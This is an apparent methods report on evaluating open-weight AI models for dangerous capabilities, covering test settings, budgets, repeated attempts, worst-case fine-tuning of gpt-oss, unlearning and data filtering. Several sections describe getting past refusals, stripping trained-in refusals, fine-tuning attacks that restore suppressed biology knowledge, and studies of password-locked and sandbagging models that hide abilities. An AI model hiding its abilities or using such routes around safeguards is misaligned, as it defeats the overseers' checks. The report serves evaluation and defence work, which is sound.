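CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommends for the length of text the model can consider, the maximum length of an answer, the randomness of the output, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the amount of reasoning. It also kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, as Z.ai advises.

Mistakes in these settings are common. When users complained about strange scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI found that many had used the wrong randomness settings, and it began to enforce the right ones on its own service. A low limit on answer length can be just as harmful. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and had to drop several hosts that allowed fewer. The way software connects to the model can also affect scores. The Chinese developer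 MiniMax reports a 23-percentage-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in mathematics using a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence, each under its own label. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. CAISI does not explain why, but the labels may have made the answers easier for the marking program to find. If so, the lower scores would understate the model's mathematical ability.

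A loss of that size would have changed the ranking. With Z.ai's prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, 95.5% and 97.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, about level with the best closed models. If each score had been 5% lower, GLM-5.2 would have ranked last of the five models in CAISI's table on all three. Using a developer's recommended prompt is fair if the tester makes the same effort for every model. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures differences in the tester's effort.

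On simpler tests, the prompt may hardly matter. Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions on the test, those differences were not statistically significant.

### Reproducing a published score

Before running new tests, a tester can repeat one that the developer has already reported. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME to rule out errors in its setup and to check that FP8 had not seriously degraded the model. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI repeated only GPQA-Diamond.

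GPQA-Diamond suits this purpose because developers' figures for it are usually reliable. Epoch AI compared them with its own results for models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most agreed closely. One exception is the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, for which Anthropic reported 65% and Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings.

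A match is weaker evidence about precision than it may seem. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the 198 questions. If the model answers each question independently, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) ≈ 0.020,

or about 2 percentage points. A loss of 1 point from quantisation would mean two more wrong answers, well within that range. If a tester ran each version once and treated the results as independent, the difference would have a standard error of 2.8 points, and only a loss of about 5.5 points would clearly stand out.

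Running each version more times makes smaller differences detectable. Suppose that half of the variance in a score comes from which questions are in the benchmark, and half from chance in the model's answers. Giving both versions the same questions removes most of the variance due to the questions from the comparison. The standard error of the difference is then about 2 points with one run of each version and 0.5 points with 16 runs of each, which would make a loss of 1 point just detectable. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this benchmark.

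If Z.ai used the FP8 version for its published scores, a match shows that CAISI served that version properly, but not how much the model lost between FP16 and FP8. Measuring that loss would require testing both versions on the same machines.

Question-and-answer benchmarks also don't test tool calls, which CAISI's hacking and software results depend on. Moonshot AI's newer checks for hosts cover tool calls, images, long answers and coding. The company says the full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers. A tester with less time could at least count malformed tool calls during the main runs and compare the rate with that of the developer's service.

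A tester who keeps adjusting the setup until the score matches tends to stop at the first run that matches by chance. It is better to decide beforehand how close the match must be, and to report the failed attempts as well.

### Setting the scaffold and the budget

CAISI gave its models tools through the ReAct agent in Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and reasons again. Using the same loop for every model makes scores easier to compare, but some models might do better with a program, or scaffold, built for them. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. CAISI acknowledges that its own scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its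 system prompt, scaffold and budget.

Each agent also needs a limit. On most agent tasks CAISI limits "weighted tokens", which count output in full, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. Total input is usually much larger than unique input, because the model reads the whole conversation again at every step. Take a run with 200,000 output tokens, 300,000 unique input tokens and 20 million total input tokens. It uses

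200,000 + 0.23 × 300,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 669,000 weighted tokens.

This total fits within the limit of one million that CAISI set for its CTF-Archive-Diamond hacking problems and for PortBench, its private test of translating programs between languages. It would exceed the 500,000 allowed on SWE-bench Verified. About 60% of the total comes from the agent rereading its history, so an agent that keeps its history short can take many more steps within the same limit.

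Token limits from different institutes may not be comparable, because the institutes may count reread text differently. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short hacking tasks. The run above would use 20.2 million tokens if text counted every time the model read it, but 500,000 if each piece of text counted once.

The same token budget also costs different amounts with different models. At the prices in CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the run would cost about $1.50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $2.60 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, if the provider charges its reduced rate for everything the model rereads. DeepSeek charges relatively more for new input but much less for rereading.

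A limit on turns does not depend on token prices. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, limit each attempt to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. They argue that a spending limit penalises models with expensive tokens, and a time limit penalises those whose provider is slow that day. In another benchmark, which gave each model two hours, the number of turns taken varied about eightfold between models. A turn limit favours models that think for a long time before each step, because they get more computing than models that act quickly.

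Lee and Brumley also ran the models in their makers' command-line tools. In OpenAI's tool, GPT-5.5 exploited one of the software flaws to run its own code, which it did not do in the standard scaffold. One success on one flaw is weak evidence that the makers' tools are better in general, but an attacker can use whichever tool works best.

### Repeated attempts and what they cost

A cheap model can make up for a low success rate by trying again. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, a user could therefore make about 44 with V4-Pro. Suppose V4-Pro solves a harder task 5% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the user can tell when one has worked. The chance of at least one success is

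1 − 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.90.

On these assumptions, the user would solve about 90% of such tasks for the price of a single attempt with the closed model. GLM-5.2 gives a much smaller advantage. It cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the price of one Opus attempt buys only two GLM-5.2 attempts, at least one of which would succeed about 10% of the time.

The calculation depends on how successes are spread across tasks. A model that averages 5% could solve every task about once in 20 attempts, or it could solve one task in ten half the time and the rest never. In the second case, 44 attempts at each task would solve about 10% of the tasks instead of 90%, and paying for more attempts would hardly help. Testers should therefore report the success rate for each task as well as the average.

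The user also has to be able to tell when the model has succeeded. An attacker can test an exploit on a private copy of the program, but a wrong answer to a chemistry question may look as convincing as the right one. On a live network, each failed attack can alert the defenders. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The price ratio may not hold on hard tasks either. AISI calculated it only from tasks that both models solve every time, where attempts are likely to end early. On a hard task, a weaker model may use its whole budget and still fail. Suppose a harder task doubles the cost of an Opus 4.5 attempt, to $25, and multiplies the cost of a V4-Pro attempt by ten, to $2.80. The price of one Opus 4.5 attempt then buys eight V4-Pro attempts instead of 44, and V4-Pro's chance of success falls to about 34%. The ratio could also rise. For a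 full run on AISI's simulated company network, Opus 4.5 cost 71 times as much as V4-Pro.

The cost comparison also depends on which closed model is chosen. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar overall ability, again on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it. At best, the price of one GPT-5.4 mini attempt would cover about two DeepSeek attempts.

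An average can hide rare successes. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 made ten attempts at the 32-step network attack. It got to step 17 on average but completed the whole attack once. If the true rate is one in ten, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one complete attack. But one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to over 40%, so ten runs are too few for anyone concerned with the worst outcome.

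### Refusals and unequal safeguards

Testers can get past refusals during a capability test by repeating the refused tasks, as AISI did with V4-Pro. Jailbreak prompts may be less useful. When CAISI tried published jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, the jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in the model's answers to malicious hacking requests. A tester who relied on them could get past a refusal and still underestimate the model.

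It also helps to measure refusals on the benchmark itself. On ten ExploitBench tasks, CAISI counted the messages each model completed before it refused to continue or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 had turned down most of the openly malicious requests in a separate test, but it never refused in up to 300 messages on these tasks, so refusals probably had little effect on its ExploitBench score.

CAISI did not test open and closed models under the same conditions.

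| Tests | Closed models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Host's filters off, trained-in refusals kept | No filters added, trained-in refusals kept |
| Safeguards and security | Host's filters on, trained-in refusals kept | No filters added, trained-in refusals kept |

Turning off the filters is the right decision for measuring what the models can do, but the public cannot use the closed models without filters. The results show how far GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in skill. An ordinary attacker facing the closed models' filters might see a smaller difference, or none. Outsiders also can't repeat the closed models' scores without the developers' permission.

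Trained-in refusals may have lowered scores on both sides, but a downloader can remove them from GLM-5.2. CAISI did not test any version with refusals removed, so its results are a lower limit on what a downloader could get from GLM-5.2, even before any fine-tuning to add skills.

### Two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2

ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model can earn up to 16 "flags" for steps ranging from reaching the faulty code to running its own code. On 8 July CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had earned 21.4% (±0.9 points) of the available flags. In their joint assessment, published on 23 July and updated in August, UK AISI and CAISI report 24% and do not mention the earlier figure.

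Chance could explain the 2.6-point difference, but it would produce a gap that large in only about 1 in 25 comparisons. This estimate assumes that the 0.9 is a standard error and that the second score has a similar one, in which case the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference.

A change in the setup could also be responsible. For the first score, CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, adjusted the scaffold to resemble the original, and turned on an optional aid called AutoNudge. The joint assessment does not list these settings. The blog post *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 flags out of 16 on the public leaderboard with AutoNudge and 9.55 without it, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. The effect on GLM-5.2 might differ, since Lee and Brumley found that coaching during a run helped some models and hurt others.

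The number of attempts and how they are averaged may also matter. The benchmark's main score is the average share of flags earned over several attempts at each flaw, according to Epoch AI. Within an attempt, a flag the model has earned still counts if its later programs fail to earn it again. A team that combined the flags from several attempts instead of averaging them would get a higher score from the same runs. The two institutes could clear this up by publishing their settings and the flags earned in each attempt.

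Until they do, readers should compare scores from the same report. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 32%, 8 points above GLM-5.2's score in that assessment. Using the score from 8 July would increase the difference to 10.6 points, although neither model had changed.

The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared before the planned release of its weights, and the institutes say the model's "hosting setup" restricted them to a selection of tests. They do not explain why, but they may not have wanted to send private questions to machines they did not control. Because of this restriction, their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. It has a wider margin of error than the estimates for the other models, which also draw on tests of other hacking skills.

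## Estimating what fine-tuning could add

Testing the published weights gives only a lower bound on C(B), the best score anyone could get from a model by spending up to B on changing it. To find out how much higher C(B) might be, an evaluator has to use worst-case fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning a private copy towards a dangerous skill, as an attacker would, and testing the result.

Strictly, such tests provide a better lower bound on what a downloader could extract, because another team might train the model more skilfully. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, write that the tests provide "tighter upper bounds", but the result is a reasonable estimate of the upper end only if the evaluator is at least as capable as the attackers of concern. Che, Casper and colleagues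 (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare this to engineering, where a building has to withstand several times its expected load.

### Choosing the attacker to imitate

The evaluator first has to decide whose resources to assume. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor. Ordinary users run the weights unchanged and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing comparable to a model developer's.

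Ordinary users can download any model that a professional team has altered and published, so an evaluator who is worried about ordinary users still has to estimate what professionals could do.

Money is only one of an attacker's limits. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues for linking capability tests to the methods security specialists use to study attackers' strategies, objectives and constraints.

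### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI did worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who is technically expert, can collect specialist data, and has good reinforcement learning software and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. It also assumes that the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, since someone who could would have little need of gpt-oss.

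That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training of gpt-oss-120b at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The attacker would still need the data, the skill and the money for failed experiments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company fine-tuned the model for the first two. It left out self-improvement because the model was far from the level of concern and modest extra training seemed unlikely to change that. In biology, the framework's "High" level means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

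One part of the training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. The other part aimed to raise its skill in one of the two fields. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for this because it can add abilities while preserving the way the model reasons. OpenAI also trained the biology version to use a web browser, since browsing had improved earlier models' results on biology tests.

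Training on the test questions would have made the results meaningless, so OpenAI kept some tests out of training. For cybersecurity it used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. It trained the model on 264 of them, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The team used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training. Because the model could browse the web, OpenAI also blocked sites that contained solutions, and saw no cheating.

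In biology, the cleanest test was TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for the study. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, then introduced mistakes for the model to diagnose. Twelve experts took the same test, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its reference.

OpenAI asked the research organisation METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw a draft and unpublished details and had an hour to question the team. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. OpenAI's resulting additions included TroubleshootingBench. The review was useful, but OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself, on a model it wanted to release.

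### What the extra training achieved

OpenAI compared the biology version with its own closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

| Biology test | Experts' reference score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
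|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower | No clear difference |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | Lower | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Lower | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |

The long questions show why removing refusals matters. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The one-point lead over o3 in the second row is less meaningful. In the model card, which reports results for a slightly different version of gpt-oss, o3 scores higher on that test.

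SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. These results look a little worse for gpt-oss's safety than OpenAI's own, in which it mostly scored below o3.

In cybersecurity, the extra training helped very little. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tried five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, each requiring a model to chain several steps together. No model completed any of them unaided. The paper implies that some models succeeded when OpenAI supplied hints, but the model card says that none did.

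Wallace and colleagues offer some reasons for the small gain. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Browsing helped little because the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses that gpt-oss had already had a lot of training on, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. Training on worked solutions and choosing the best of several proposed steps added no more than four points.

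The team also estimated how far repeated attempts would get an attacker. Its formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and α measures how much each retry adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts achieve only as much as 10 independent ones, because later attempts tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. Fitting this curve to gpt-oss gave 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. The model card mentions only 16 attempts per challenge, so the figure is a long extrapolation. OpenAI thinks this many attempts might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine, but would deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

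OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that fine-tuning had not brought gpt-oss to High capability in biology or cybersecurity. The results support that conclusion for the training OpenAI tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and included no examples of unknown flaws in real software, and that more elaborate scaffolds might have produced better results.

### Was the added risk small?

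OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers could already do with other open-weight models. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk that one release adds. Absolute risk also includes the danger from what attackers could do before the release.

For a given test and budget, let C_new(B) be the best score an attacker could reach with the new model, and C_old(B) the best score with any model already available. The added capability is

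M(B) = C_new(B) − C_old(B), or zero if that is negative.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the three rival open-weight models, because it lacked the capacity to train them all. As a partial substitute, it tested Perplexity's Deep Research, a product apparently based on DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Fine-tuning might have raised the rivals' scores too, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's advantage. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little. For example, if the same fine-tuning had added 3 points to DeepSeek R1-0528's score, gpt-oss's lead of 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests would have shrunk to between 0 and 2.

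It weakens any claim about absolute risk. The study doesn't show how capable the best open-weight model of August 2025 would have been after the same training. A developer that wants to show that open-weight models remain below a dangerous level has to fine-tune the strongest of them, even if another company made it.

The claim about marginal risk is incomplete because it rests only on scores. A model that only equals its rivals in skill can still help attackers if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune, and gpt-oss-120b fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use as a factor they did not measure. Ease of use would matter most to skilled developers with one machine, whereas the study assumed a much richer attacker.

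The average can also hide an important lead on a single test. Gpt-oss was significantly better than all three rival open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, even before the extra training. If the inability to diagnose failed experiments is what stops a would-be attacker, that lead matters more than a tie on the other tests.

The results are also dated. Better fine-tuning methods may have raised C(B) for gpt-oss, but its marginal risk has probably fallen, because an attacker could apply those methods to newer, stronger open-weight models. Those models need their own tests. No model in OpenAI's study completed a simulated network unaided, but in 2026 Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack, on a different network, once in ten attempts. A score below o3, the reference for "not High" in 2025, does not show how a 2026 model compares with today's best models.

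Another problem with judging releases only by their marginal risk is that a model's release can look less significant because other developers went first, even though the model is no less capable. This happened with gpt-oss during the study. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before the study was finished and narrowed the gap between gpt-oss and its best rival.

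Suppose six developers in turn each release a model that scores 4 points above the best one available. Each can truthfully say that it added only 4 points, but together they have raised the level by 24. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the cumulative trend, and set "red lines", which are outcomes that no release may make possible. They also suggest lighter testing for models well behind the closed frontier. That works only until the frontier is far above the dangerous level, because a model well behind it can then still be dangerous.

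### Who has repeated the exercise

Before gpt-oss, developers had mostly reported how often the released model refused harmful requests. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks that alter the model. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still identified only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. This is consistent with the RAND review's findings.

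Z.ai has since endorsed the method. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI, published in November 2026, calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". According to the framework, selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, then Z.ai widened access through its API, and it published the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. That account does not mention whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous. The results of such a test would be valuable because GLM-5.3 can write working exploits for Firefox.

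Other developers may have run these tests without publishing them. A reader who finds no result for a model should treat the effect of fine-tuning as unknown.

### Testing the method on hidden abilities

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and sees no improvement cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training failed to bring it out. Researchers have studied this by hiding an ability in a model and checking whether fine-tuning can recover it.

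Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then used fine-tuning to try to recover the full performance without the password. Because they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance fine-tuning failed to recover. Their main experiments covered programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

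Very little training was usually enough to recover the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, a single good example often recovered most of it, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each multiple-choice answer carries less information. Examples from one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on one subject could unlock another that had a different password.

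Fine-tuning failed in several situations:

- **Poor examples.** When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their real ability, however many examples they saw. An evaluator will face this problem when a model knows more than the people or models providing the examples.
- **Examples the model could not imitate.** On explaining errors in code, training on good reference answers still left a large gap.
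- **No successes to reward.** Reinforcement learning needs some correct attempts to reinforce. It recovered most of the performance in programming, but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated one that solved almost nothing.
- **Training on the wrong subject.** Examples from a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

The third failure is relevant to gpt-oss because all versions scored zero on the simulated networks without help, so reinforcement learning on those networks would have had no complete successes to reward. OpenAI trained on easier puzzles instead. A score of zero after that training is weaker evidence that the model can't attack networks than a zero after training on examples of successful attacks would be.

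Password locks may also be easier to open than natural ones. In a small experiment, models that learned the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, warns that its success with fine-tuning may not carry over to models that hide abilities for reasons of their own. The study used ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often such an audit would work.

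*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) builds a harder case by adding training that changes the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, when the password is missing. It also reports that writing the beginning of the model's answer for it partly recovers the hidden ability. This method needs no examples or training, so evaluators can use it when they have no good examples to train on.

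Che and colleagues studied "unlearning", training that is supposed to remove knowledge from a finished model. They applied eight methods to Llama 3 8B to suppress biology knowledge with dangerous uses, and took several versions from each, for 65 models. They then tried five attacks that search for better prompts and six that alter the weights or the model's internal activity. The table gives scores for the original model and four of the eight methods on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets about 25%, and on MT-Bench, which measures the quality of longer answers.

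| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best prompt attack | After best alteration | MT-Bench before attack (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

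An evaluator who tried only prompts would have thought that Representation Rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge. Fine-tuning restored most of it within 16 weight updates, using at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single update restored more than 25 points.

Tamper Attack Resistance is the exception. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the score of the model trained with this method by more than 10 points, but the training had also left the model barely able to write fluently. Any evaluation of resistance therefore also needs to measure the model's usefulness. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared set of tools for these experiments, reports both.

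Fine-tuning was also a good guide to what prompts could do. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private attack from AISI on 60. All 65 were derived from one small model, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

### Knowledge a model never learned

Unlearning is meant to suppress knowledge a model already has. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning then has to add the knowledge rather than uncover it, which should take more work.

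*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data, and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strong filter removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final one. The researchers also combined filtering with safeguards added after training.

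According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The best defences added after training last only several hundred steps when another team attacks them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

Thousands of steps may still be cheap. The same paper points out that the attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars, whereas OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget. Each step would cost more on a larger model, and an attacker would also have to find suitable training material, though it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. An evaluator should therefore convert steps into money and labour before calling a model resistant.

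An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a textbook or paper with the answer. An attacker can find such documents with a search engine, so a fair test of a filtered model gives it access to the relevant literature. A model that knows nothing about a subject may still be worse at finding and using the right documents, but *Open Technical Problems* reports no known direct test of this in large models.

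The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging, but also less direct. OpenAI filtered out some harmful material and roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets. It then removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that halving, and compared the two. In biology, gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains. But about half of the data in those biology datasets remained, and the two models differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of what removing a subject entirely would do.

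Filtering also seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole area of science. It is harder for hacking because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps with the knowledge needed to write and defend it.

Moonshot tried filtering anyway with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 9.5 points below an unfiltered version on the company's security test. An evaluator could measure how durable that difference is by fine-tuning the published weights at several budgets, say $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and testing each version on tasks kept out of the training. If $1,000 of fine-tuning eliminated the difference, the filtering would hardly slow a serious attacker. If most of the difference remained at $100,000, that would be evidence of a lasting effect, provided that the evaluator's training had worked on other models. Giving the model security manuals during the same tests would show how much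 of the difference an attacker could make up without training it.

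## Choosing benchmarks and checking the developer's own scores

Fine-tuning, a better scaffold or more attempts can raise a score only if the test leaves room for improvement. If every model scores near the maximum, the test hides real differences between them. Equally capable models can also score differently if one has already seen the answers. Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so a table of accurate scores can still mislead.

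### What makes a test informative

A test separates two models best when its questions are neither too easy nor too hard for them. Suppose a stronger model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are three times a weaker model's on every question. The last column gives how many questions it would take for the difference in scores to be twice its standard error, if the questions are equally hard and the results are independent.

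| Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | about 28 |
| 95% | 98.3% | about 240 |
| 1% | 2.9% | about 410 |

Many well-known tests have become too easy for the leading models. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and three American models in April 2026, all four scored between 90% and 100% on each of three mathematics benchmarks. Those benchmarks have only 30 to 58 problems each, so they are of little use for determining which model is best at mathematics.

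Some of the questions should also be held out, meaning that they are unpublished and developers cannot have trained on them. CAISI used two such tests: PortBench, its own test of translating programs, and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A few outside organisations may have seen the semi-private puzzles.

The tester should choose all the tests before seeing any results. Suppose two equally good models are compared on 20 tests and each wins ten by chance. Either developer could then publish a table of accurate scores that shows only its own model's wins.

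### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two sets of tests

According to DeepSeek's published scores, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's nine benchmarks, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows six of the nine, with GPT-5.4 mini for comparison.

| Benchmark | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
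| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Public | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | no score |

V4 Pro also beat Opus 4.6 by 1 to 5 points on the three mathematics tests. Taken alone, the mathematics tests and the first three rows support DeepSeek's claim that the two models were close. CAISI's lower estimate comes from the tests in the last three rows, none of which DeepSeek's report included. The two organisations therefore disagree mainly about which tests to count.

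Chance accounts for some of the pattern. In July, CAISI reported standard errors of 5.4 points for V4 Pro's PortBench score and 4.0 points for Claude Opus 4.8's similar score. If Opus 4.6's standard error is also about 4 points, the true gap on PortBench could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points. The gaps of 1 point on GPQA-Diamond and 5 points on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance alone.

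### Why the scores might differ

The difficulty of a test also affects how large the gap between two models looks. On PortBench, Opus 4.6's odds of success were roughly 1.9 times V4 Pro's. The same advantage on GPQA-Diamond would produce a lead of only 4 or 5 points, because both models score near the top. That test's 198 questions are too few to reliably distinguish a lead of that size from the 1-point difference CAISI measured.

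Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, could have raised V4 Pro's scores on the public tests. But GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same pattern of scores, trailing Opus 4.6 by 4 points on GPQA-Diamond, 6 on SWE-bench Verified and 19 on PortBench. OpenAI's model may also have seen public questions, so the similarity doesn't rule out contamination, but it does make the pattern alone poor evidence that DeepSeek trained on the tests. Better evidence would come from testing models on software faults like those in SWE-bench Verified but reported after V4 Pro's release. A contaminated model should lose more points on the new faults than other models do.

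DeepSeek may also have reported the tests that suited its model. CTF-Archive-Diamond fits this explanation, since its puzzles are public and V4 Pro still trailed by 14 points. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's full score from a sample of the 285 puzzles. An outsider could list the common public benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report and run both models on all of them. If V4 Pro did consistently worse on the missing tests than on the reported ones, selection would explain much of the disagreement. That would not prove DeepSeek chose tests to favor its model, because a developer may just report the tests it used while building the model.

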